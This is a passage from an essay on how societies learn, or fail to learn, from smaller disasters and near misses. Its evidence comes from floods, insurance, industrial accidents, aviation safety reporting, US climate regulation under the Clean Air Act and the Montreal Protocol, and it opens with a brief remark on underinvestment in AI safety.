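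Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. Their planner knows the risks and acts for all of humanity, so the result describes what people should pay, and they may pay much less. Their paper also weakens the hope that growth will close this gap in time. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and think that people must solve alignment on the first critical try. If a takeover came before people were rich enough, or worried enough, to pay for safety, later wealth could not reverse it.

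## What people and organisations learn from near misses and smaller disasters

Real people, unlike the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, learn about danger partly by living through smaller disasters. Floods, storms and industrial accidents happen often enough for researchers to study what people learn from them.

### Places that suffered the same disaster twice

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. Both events in a pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers judged whether the second event was more hazardous than the first, for example because more rain fell, and whether it did more harm, counting deaths, costs and disruption. They also judged whether more people and property were exposed, how vulnerable these were,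 and how well the authorities managed the risk.

Most places had learned something from the first event. Management improved in 71% of the pairs, and vulnerability fell in 80%. The second event did less harm in 20 pairs and more harm in 13. In Jakarta, for example, a flood in 2007 killed 79 people and did €1.3 billion of direct damage. Officials then mapped the areas at risk and trained residents to respond, and Indonesia set up a national disaster agency. The next major flood, in 2013, killed 38 people and did €0.76 billion of damage. But the 2013 flood was also smaller, so preparation doesn't explain the whole drop. In 18 of the 20 pairs where harm fell, the second event was no more hazardous than the first.

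Preparation faces a harder test when the second event is worse, as it was in 18 pairs:

| Hazard of the second event | Pairs | Less harm | About the same harm | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat greater | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much greater | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven events in the last row unprecedented, because local people had probably never experienced anything like them. One was a 2014 rainstorm in Malmö, Sweden, of a size expected about once in 135 years. It overwhelmed the sewers, flooded basements and did €66 million of damage. An earlier storm there, of a size expected about once in 24 years, had done €6 million of damage. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a dam to its water supply and worked out ways to reduce demand, but a four-year drought that began in 2015 still almost emptied its reserves.

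The researchers suggest two reasons for these failures. Levees, sewers and reservoirs work only up to the size of event their engineers planned for. Governments also tend to improve protection after a disaster, when the one they have just experienced seems the most likely to happen again.

In the two pairs where a worse event did less harm, governments had spent heavily and improved warnings and emergency services as well as construction. The Danube flood of 2013 had a higher peak flow than the flood of 2002, but damage in Germany and Austria fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. The two countries had invested about €3.6 billion between the floods, so the damage avoided in 2013 alone may have repaid nearly half of it. The success in Barcelona is less clear. A storm there in 2018 brought slightly more rain than one in 1995 and did about a tenth of the damage, but the rain fell over 21 hours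 instead of four, which may have given the sewers more time to drain it.

The 45 pairs are not a random sample of the world's disasters, and seven unprecedented events are too few to give a reliable failure rate. This evidence does support one of the seven conditions for spillover, that a remedy must still work at the larger scale. Kreibich and colleagues think the methods used in Barcelona and on the Danube might also work against unprecedented events if governments adopted them in advance, but none of the seven events shows this.

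### Near misses can make people feel safer

If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, the city escapes by luck. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who interpret such a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss, because people conclude that they can withstand the hazard. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how the event could have hurt them and see it as a disaster that almost happened, which makes them more likely to protect themselves.

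In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) presented people with a hurricane threat. Some participants also heard about an earlier near miss that had done no harm, others about one with obvious bad consequences, and others about neither. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups. They felt more optimistic, but were no more willing to take risks in general.

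Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which both professional risk experts and members of the public became less cautious about flood insurance and evacuation after a near miss.

It can be reasonable to feel safer after surviving a storm, if the storm tested your defences. Suppose a town thinks its sea wall is equally likely to be strong, with a 10% chance of failing in a big storm, or weak, with a 50% chance. Overall, it expects the wall to fail in 30% of big storms. If a big storm hits the wall and the wall holds, it is now more likely to be a strong one, and the town should lower its estimate to about 24%. But if the storm turns away at the last moment, the town has learned nothing about the wall, so feeling safer would be a mistake and the estimate should stay at 30%.

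These experiments asked people about imaginary storms, but the results from real evacuations are more hopeful. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Later that year, Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what people decided to do about Fran. However, Bertha did strike nearby, which may have kept people from concluding that hurricanes were harmless.

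### Flood insurance and forgetting

When a flood causes damage, people respond only slightly and temporarily. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied who bought flood insurance in the United States. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a house that has flooded, so a change in sales after a flood probably reflects a change in how worried people are.

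Gallagher studied 643 large regional floods between 1990 and 2007, comparing insurance in the communities they hit with insurance in the same communities the year before. Policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above the pre-flood level. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. If another flood came, the same rise and fall happened again.

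Most communities had decades of flood records and detailed maps of the properties at risk, so a new flood should not have changed people's minds much. The pattern is consistent with people giving recent floods too much weight, because they forget older ones or because new residents never knew about them. Insurance declined faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. However, counties where many people moved in did not show a clearly different pattern.

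People also seem to have reacted to seeing a flood without considering what it indicated about their own risk. Sales rose by about the same amount after expensive floods as after less expensive ones. In communities that had not flooded but received the same local television news as one that had, sales rose about a third as much, whether or not the two communities had similar flood histories.

Even after repeated disasters, most people at risk remain uninsured. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* reports that Hurricane Irene flooded parts of New York City in 2011, yet when Hurricane Sandy struck a year later, only 20% of households in the area it flooded had insurance. Sandy killed 43 people and did about $19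 billion of damage in the city.

Forgetting matters most when people have to choose protection again every year. Gallagher suggests selling insurance that lasts several years or renews automatically, so that a decision made soon after a flood would still apply after the worry had faded. A law or a permanent agency can keep protection in place for a whole country in the same way.

### Levees and the disasters people stop seeing

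Yudkowsky's example of people building on a flood plain once minor floods stop is called the *levee effect*, and it can make a large flood more destructive. The geographer Gilbert White was already describing it in the 1940s.

Suppose a river floods a town in one year out of ten and destroys 100 houses each time, for an average loss of 10 houses a year. The town builds a levee that reduces the chance of a flood to one in a hundred a year. If nobody builds anything new, the average loss falls to one house a year. But if the town grows until a flood would destroy 1,000 houses, the average is back to 10 a year. The levee may still have been a good idea, since people get to use the land. But it has replaced survivable floods with a rarer disaster ten times as large, and has removed the reminders that might have led people to prepare for it.

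A levee built for a flood expected once in a hundred years has about a 26% chance of facing a larger one during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). In *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees* (2012), Ludy and Kondolf surveyed people in a new housing development behind levees in Stockton, California, and found that they generally did not understand they were at risk, although 70% had a university degree. American flood maps did not count such land as part of the flood plain, so officials had not told them about the risk.

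Partial success against smaller dangers could weaken protection against all-or-nothing threats. If better hospitals and vaccines ended ordinary epidemics, people might cut the budget for disease monitoring or permit riskier laboratory work, even though the danger from an engineered virus was unchanged. A government can avoid the levee effect by restricting building behind the levee, but it then has to keep enforcing the restriction through decades without a flood.

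### What voters reward

Voters may give politicians little reason to maintain protection in quiet years. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief, but spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

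Preparedness spending was unusually good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising it by 1%, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. They put the total at about $15 per dollar when they included benefits in later years and allowed for interest and wear. This is an average, and further projects might return less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about one-sixteenth as much.

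When a county suffered more damage, it received more relief, but its preparedness spending did not rise significantly. If voters reward only the response to a disaster, politicians can learn from every disaster how to be seen helping and still not prevent the next one.

But votes may be a poor guide to what people want. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would put relief first. Respondents still preferred prevention after considering arguments on both sides, and a majority did so even among groups that distrusted government. Survey answers commit people to nothing, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were about as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

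They think voters may fail to reward prevention because they hear less about it than about relief, much as Leigh suggested. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief, but that state legislators were not using this support.

If Gilens and colleagues are right, the neglect of prevention should be easier to fix than Healy and Malhotra's results suggest, though experiencing a disaster may not fix it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had experienced disasters did not consistently give more to preparedness, whether the researchers measured experience by people's own reports or by records of local disasters.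 More patient people gave more. In experiments, support for preparedness also rose when people learned that it was effective or that it cost less than they might have thought. These results support Wiener's case for arguing directly.

More recent evidence on elections is mixed. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City cope with water shortages. The party behind it did better in neighbourhoods with the programme than in similar ones without it. Families could see this protection at home, and it made them less dependent on poor water sources before the next shortage. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* examined a Californian policy that temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. It found no overall reward for incumbents,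 and only a modest one where insurers had previously caused little disruption. Protection against an all-or-nothing threat would be even harder to notice, unless it was also useful in ordinary years.

### Heinrich's triangle

Companies have more control than voters over what they monitor, and many have tried to prevent large accidents by reducing small ones. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that shrinking the base would also shrink the top.

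A ratio between small and large accidents does not show that they have the same causes. Suppose 40 workers a year at a chemical plant are hurt in falls. The plant also has two gas leaks a year, which hurt nobody, but each has a 1% chance of causing an explosion. If the managers install handrails and prevent 30 of the falls, the injury rate drops by three-quarters, but the chance of an explosion is still about 2% a year.

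Saloniemi and Oksanen found in *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998) that years with more recorded accidents in the Finnish construction industry tended to have fewer deaths. One possible reason is that companies that record minor accidents carefully are also more careful about serious ones. If so, pressure to lower the number of recorded accidents could do harm.

Heinrich's idea works better when the small accident is an early stage of the large one. A worker who slips from a ladder and bruises an arm could have broken their neck instead, so a better ladder prevents both injuries.

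### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without draining any. The gauge could measure only about the bottom ten feet, and it showed the level falling while the liquid rose above 150 feet. The liquid overflowed into an old relief system that vented into the open air. Its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

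BP had been watching its rate of personal injuries, which was low. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded that the low rate had misled the company about how well it controlled fires, leaks and explosions. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reached the same conclusion about BP's American refineries in general. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and other common accidents, so they are a very poor measure of the risk that a tower will overflow.

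The Safety Board found that the same relief system had released flammable vapour at least eight times before, and that pressures and liquid levels had been abnormally high during most of the tower's recent start-ups. BP did not investigate those start-ups as near misses. Because they had ended without an explosion, they could look ordinary to the people running the unit.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers often count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Insulating foam had broken off and hit shuttles on many flights without destroying one, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died during the return to Earth.

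### Why aviation learns from small incidents

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

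The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system because pilots might not trust the aviation authority, which can punish them. The authority normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for dangers and send out alerts.

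Flying has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra, in *Airline safety* (2024), calculate that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training all contributed, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from incident reports. Still, they show that an industry can keep learning as its disasters become rarer, which neither the near-miss experiments nor Gallagher's results would suggest.

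Aviation differs from Texas City mainly in recording events that can lead to a crash, such as an early descent, even when no one is hurt. Texas City counted injuries, but a sprained ankle is not a step towards an explosion. Reporting a mistake in aviation also protects the person who made it, whereas a target for injuries gives workers a reason to hide them. Because airlines fly similar aircraft under similar rules, thousands of crews can learn from one crew's mistake. Oil refineries could collect the same kind of information by recording leaks, failed alarms and overfilled towers, and many have done more of this since 2005.

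Organisations also have to act on the reports they collect. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that March that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had access to this information but had not moved the helicopter route.

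### From floods and refineries to unprecedented threats

Some of these results probably understate how hard it is to prepare for unfamiliar threats. The storm in Malmö was unprecedented for its residents, but engineers elsewhere had seen worse, and everyone understood how rain floods a basement. The first attack with an engineered virus might have effects that nobody has seen anywhere. If cities fail to prepare for a larger version of a familiar storm, they are unlikely to prepare well for something unfamiliar without outside help.

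Some studies may exaggerate how hard it is to turn smaller disasters into lasting protection. Gallagher studied householders who had to pay for protection again each year. A government that builds a telescope to look for asteroids doesn't depend on everyone staying worried, although it does have to keep funding the astronomers. Officials and scientists who specialise in a threat can also study near misses more carefully than a participant reading about an imaginary hurricane. But specialists also treated near misses as evidence of safety before the Columbia and Texas City disasters, so expertise helps only if somebody has the job of asking how close each incident came to disaster.

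Aviation's method is the most promising one to copy, but it relies on evidence from repeated disasters, which no programme against an all-or-nothing threat can have. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and some crash, so investigators can find out which kinds of incident lead to crashes and whether a remedy makes crashes rarer. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a disaster, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of disaster per trial is below 3/n. Three million safe flights, which the world's airlines complete in about a month, are enough to show that the chance of a crash is below one in a million per flight. Showing in the same way that the chance of human extinction is below 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years.

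Incident reports can help people estimate and reduce c, the chance that a danger causes a catastrophe at all, in the product p = c × g × e. There are far fewer incidents, or none, from which to learn about g, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e, the chance that it then kills everyone. For example, people could use a register of laboratory accidents to learn how often microbes escape and which safeguards failed. But they can't learn the effects of the worst possible leak from minor ones, however many there are, so they need experiments, models and argument to estimate how often an escape would end civilisation.

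## Air-quality regulation and its effects on ozone and climate protection

Air pollution is a continuing harm, so campaigners against it get more than one chance to act. Carbon dioxide comes from many of the same chimneys and exhaust pipes as smoke, but nobody can see or smell it, and most of the people it will harm live elsewhere or are not yet born. American officials nevertheless tried to limit it under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed to reduce smog.

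### The London smog of 1952

On 5 December 1952 a layer of warm air settled over London and trapped the cold air beneath it, along with smoke from the coal that households were burning to keep warm. The smoke stayed for five days. The government first estimated that about 4,000 more people died than usual. Deaths stayed high for the rest of the winter, and officials blamed influenza. Bell, Davis and Fletcher re-examined the records in 2004 and found that only an extremely severe influenza epidemic could explain most of the later deaths. They put the total at about 12,000.

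Parliament took three and a half years to pass a law in response. Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible, wrote privately that the government could not do very much but could seem to be very busy. The government appointed a committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver, which recommended cutting smoke in heavily populated areas by about 80% within 10 to 15 years. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative member of Parliament, then introduced his own bill, but withdrew it when the government promised to write one.

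The Clean Air Act of 1956 banned dark smoke from chimneys and let local councils create areas where people could burn only smokeless fuel. Householders in these areas could get public funds for at least 70% of the cost of converting their fireplaces. Parliament did not pass the law quickly, even though the smog had killed thousands of people and Coventry and Manchester already had smokeless zones before it.

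The Act did much less about sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas that also comes from burning coal. Power companies built taller chimneys, which spread the gas over a wider area without reducing the amount emitted. This helped people who lived nearby but did not work at a larger scale, because some of the sulphur drifted to Scandinavia, where it made lakes too acidic for fish.

### How an American law against smog came to cover greenhouse gases

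In the United States, a 1948 smog killed 20 people in the steel town of Donora, Pennsylvania, and car exhaust regularly covered Los Angeles in haze. Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act in 1970, the year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress defined an air pollutant as almost any substance that enters the air, and it listed effects on climate among the harms to public "welfare" that EPA should consider. In 1977, after a court fight over lead in petrol, Congress also made clear that EPA did not have to wait for proof of harm. Section 202(a), as quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), requires EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted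 this wording because of lead, a local poison, but it suited a slow, global danger like climate change even better.

Nineteen organisations asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under this section. EPA refused in 2003, and Massachusetts and 11 other states challenged the refusal. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA could decline to regulate them only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not decide whether they did.

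EPA had also argued that Massachusetts had no right to sue, because American cars contributed too little to warming and growing emissions from China and India would cancel out any reduction. The majority answered that governments rarely solve a huge problem all at once and that a reduction at home would slow the global increase whatever other countries did.

EPA concluded in its 2009 *endangerment finding* that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, for example through heat waves and rising seas, and that American vehicles contribute to the danger. These vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. EPA acknowledged that it would usually want a larger share before acting against a local pollutant, but it reasoned that every contributor had to do its part to avoid a tragedy of the commons.

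The finding obliged EPA to set standards, the first of which applied to cars from the 2012 model year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expected the standards it adopted in 2024 to prevent about 8.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. That is about four and a half times what the American transport sector emitted in 2022. The old law was very useful to people who wanted to limit greenhouse gases, because Congress had never passed a law ordering EPA to do so.

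### The repeal of the endangerment finding

That advantage was also a weakness. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the finding. EPA proposed to withdraw it in August and did so in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), a rule that took effect on 20 April 2026. The same rule ended all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. EPA gave three main reasons:

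- "Air pollution" in section 202(a) means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it does not include gases that do harm by changing the global climate.
- Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question of great economic and political importance, and it never clearly authorised EPA to decide how the country should respond to climate change.
- The standards are futile. Even if American vehicles stopped emitting greenhouse gases altogether, the world would be only about 0.037 °C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be.

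EPA had also proposed to reject the finding's scientific basis, but it did not adopt that argument in the final rule. It kept the vehicle standards that served the law's original purpose by limiting ordinary pollutants such as soot, but ended the part of the programme that used the law to protect the climate.

The futility argument could be used to excuse every source of emissions. If each source were as small as American vehicles, about 25 of them would account for the whole problem, yet one could say of each that stopping its emissions would make no real difference. EPA itself had rejected this reasoning in 2009.

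The argument about the meaning of "air pollution" is more serious, because if EPA were right, a law against local pollution could not be used against a global threat. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), by a lawyer who once wrote a brief supporting EPA's reading, concludes that the Supreme Court's 2007 decision rules that reading out. He points out that the Court rarely changes its interpretation of a statute and that Congress can correct a mistake by passing a law. But none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, and later decisions have limited EPA's power. In 2014 the Court largely rejected EPA's attempt to extend greenhouse gas permits to factories and other fixed sources, and in 2022 it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

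Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the repeal. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that 24 states joined a second lawsuit a month later. On 5 October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, and also refused to delay the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The court could still restore the finding, but the standards are not in force in the meantime.

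In September 2026 EPA also repealed most of the greenhouse gas standards it had set for power plants in 2024, including requirements that some plants capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the repeal rests mainly on cost and feasibility, so a court could uphold it without deciding whether the Clean Air Act covers climate change. On the same day EPA proposed to repeal the remaining standards, partly for the reasons it had given for ending the vehicle standards.

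A borrowed law can even block other protection. In 2024 New York passed a law that would have charged large fossil fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years to pay for adapting to climate change. Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck it down in August 2026 because federal law, including the Clean Air Act, takes precedence. She held that EPA's withdrawal of the endangerment finding made no difference, because Congress had left it to EPA to decide whether to regulate. New York has appealed. If higher courts agree, the Clean Air Act could prevent states from acting on climate change even while EPA did nothing.

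The endangerment finding lasted 16 years, a long time for a policy that Congress never voted for. But it depended on a judgment that a later administration could try to reverse without a new law, much as the Bush administration could cancel Project Impact. A lasting organisation with a legal duty is therefore not enough to sustain protection if the organisation can decide that the duty does not apply.

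### Protecting the ozone layer before the harm was proved

The ozone layer had its own treaty from the start. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would slowly rise into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there, and each chlorine atom they released could destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured ozone loss caused by CFCs.

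In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic hole. That same month, aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause, and an international panel confirmed this in 1988. In 1990, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

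They had therefore acted on a theory, a first ban and an unexplained ozone hole, before anyone could identify a person who had developed cancer because of CFCs. This supports Wiener's view that people can argue successfully for protection against a harm they have not experienced. The precaution also cost industry more than the Los Alamos physicists' calculations or the pause in recombinant DNA research.

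But the feared harm was a familiar disease, skin cancer, and preventing it cost little compared with the benefits. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports American government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion by cutting its own. It therefore had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did, which is rarely true of carbon dioxide. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the replacements.

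CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of CFC-12, one of the most common, warms the planet about 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 restrictions on CFCs would prevent emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This was five to six times the reduction countries had promised under the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty.

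The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated the avoided warming at 0.5 to 1 °C by the middle of this century. The estimate assumes that, without the treaty, use of these chemicals would have kept growing by 3 to 3.5% a year, which amounts to a six- to ninefold increase from 1987 to 2050. People might have cut back before then because of the cancers or the cost of the chemicals, in which case the treaty prevented less warming than estimated. Still, it is probably the largest known case of spillover to the climate, and it did not require anyone to care about warming.

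### What the Kigali Amendment adds

Companies first replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone. But a tonne of the HFC commonly used in car air conditioners warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. As more people bought air conditioners, HFCs began adding to global warming.

In 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% in stages. Rich countries started in 2019 and should finish in 2036, and the last developing countries have until 2047. The 2022 assessment estimated that HFCs would have added 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 without controls, but will add only about 0.04 °C if countries comply.

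Unlike the original treaty, the Kigali Amendment was a deliberate response to a climate threat. Its members already had officials who knew the industry, a fund that paid poorer countries to switch chemicals, and procedures for setting dates and checking compliance. Companies again had substitutes to sell. In 2020, Congress passed a separate law ordering the EPA to phase HFCs down, so the US programme does not rest on the endangerment finding.

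The same organisation could not easily do this for carbon dioxide. Refrigerators still work with a different chemical, but an economy that runs on coal, oil and gas would have to replace much of its equipment to stop burning them. The Kigali Amendment shows that an organisation can take on a problem it was not created to solve, at least when the new problem resembles the old one and the solution does not threaten the companies involved.

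### Health benefits as a reason to cut emissions

A government that replaces coal to protect the climate also cuts soot and other pollutants that kill people nearby. In 2013 Jason West and colleagues combined a model of the energy system with one of air pollution and with studies of how pollution affects death rates. They estimated that the cleaner air from a moderately ambitious global climate policy would prevent about 0.5 million premature deaths in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100, give or take roughly 40%.

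They valued the lives saved at between $50 and $380 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In 2030 and 2050 this was more than the cost of avoiding the most expensive tonne, so the policy would have been worthwhile even if carbon dioxide were harmless. The result depends on the value assigned to a life and on how polluted the air would have been without the policy. The policy is still close to the ideal case for Baum's view, because people would get most of the health benefit soon and near home.

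A power company can reduce air pollution without cutting carbon dioxide. It can spray a mixture of water and crushed limestone through the smoke, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide but not the carbon dioxide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coal plant does $100 million of damage to health each year, and that a filter costing $20 million a year prevents 90% of that damage. Closing the plant would bring a health benefit of $100 million a year before the filter is fitted, but only $10 million a year afterwards. The people who campaigned for clean air would then have little reason left to campaign against the plant.

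China followed this path on a huge scale. After severe smog in Beijing in early 2013, the government set targets for cleaner air, and power companies fitted filters across the country. Over the following decade, sulphur dioxide emissions fell by well over half, while carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a fifth. The government also restricted coal burning in and around some cities, so concern about health helped the climate somewhat. Without the filters, the government might have had to restrict coal much more.

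Evidence that health benefits win support for climate policy is also weak. In experiments that Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath published in 2016, Americans who read about benefits such as better health were no more likely to support climate policy than those who read the usual arguments about climate risk. Such experiments test how voters respond to a few paragraphs of text, so they don't show how years of smog affect support or how governments make decisions.

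The American repeals are a more direct test. When EPA adopted the 2024 power plant standards, it expected them to prevent 1,200 premature deaths in 2035 and bring $120 billion in health benefits through 2047, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*. Two years later, it repealed most of them. EPA (2026) projects that the repeal will save $310 billion.

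The influence of co-benefits also depends on whether officials count them. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 2024 analyses of the vehicle standards put a monetary value on the health effects of cleaner air, while EPA's 2026 analysis of the repeal did not, because EPA considered the estimates too uncertain. Leaving these effects out amounts to valuing them at zero, which a new administration can do even when the effects themselves haven't changed.

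### Warming that cleaner air revealed

Some air-quality measures, such as cutting sulphur pollution, also cause warming to happen sooner. Sulphur dioxide forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. They also make clouds brighter, because water condenses on them as many small droplets instead of fewer large ones. Sulphur pollution has therefore offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, estimated in 2021 that greenhouse gases had warmed the planet by 1.0 to 2.0 °C by the 2010s, while other human influences, mainly aerosol particles, had cooled it by 0 to 0.8 °C. At the midpoints of these ranges, greenhouse gases caused 1.5 °C of warming and the cooling offset 0.4 °C of it, so people experienced about 1.1 °C. If all the particles disappeared, the offset 0.4 °C of warming would appear even if nobody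 burned any more coal.

East Asia, mainly China, recently cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by about 75%, which removed a large share of the particles in its air. Using eight climate models, Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2025) estimated that the cut raised the global average temperature by 0.07 ± 0.05 °C. They consider the cut a main reason why warming has sped up since about 2010.

Shipping is a smaller and more disputed case. In January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues had estimated in 2018 that this would cut deaths from ship pollution by about a third, from roughly 400,000 a year. After the limit took effect, many of the bright trails that ships used to leave in the clouds over otherwise clean oceans also disappeared.

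Tianle Yuan and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the change could double the rate of global warming during the 2020s. That year, George Jordan and Matthew Henry used a different climate model and found an average warming of only about 0.05 °C over the decade. Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues concluded that the effect on temperature is too small to tell apart from natural variation. The estimates differ mainly because scientists do not know exactly how much the particles brighten clouds.

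None of this is a good reason to keep emitting sulphur. The particles wash out of the air within days or weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so a society would have to keep polluting to mask the warming. Polluted air kills millions of people each year. Governments could offset some of the unmasked warming by cutting methane, a greenhouse gas that breaks down after about a decade and also helps to form smog.

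Sulphur pollution, the smaller harm, also concealed the larger harm of greenhouse warming while societies were deciding how worried to be. It grew quickly after the Second World War and is one reason the planet warmed so little between the 1940s and the 1970s. People who relied on experience during those decades would have underestimated the danger from greenhouse gases and learned of their mistake only after cleaning the air.

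### Methods carried over better than the motive

Besides laws and agencies, efforts against older pollutants produced ways to measure and limit emissions. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries had promised to end production by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped scientists trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Some of the same monitoring networks track carbon dioxide and methane, so a country would find it harder to hide a broken promise to cut them.

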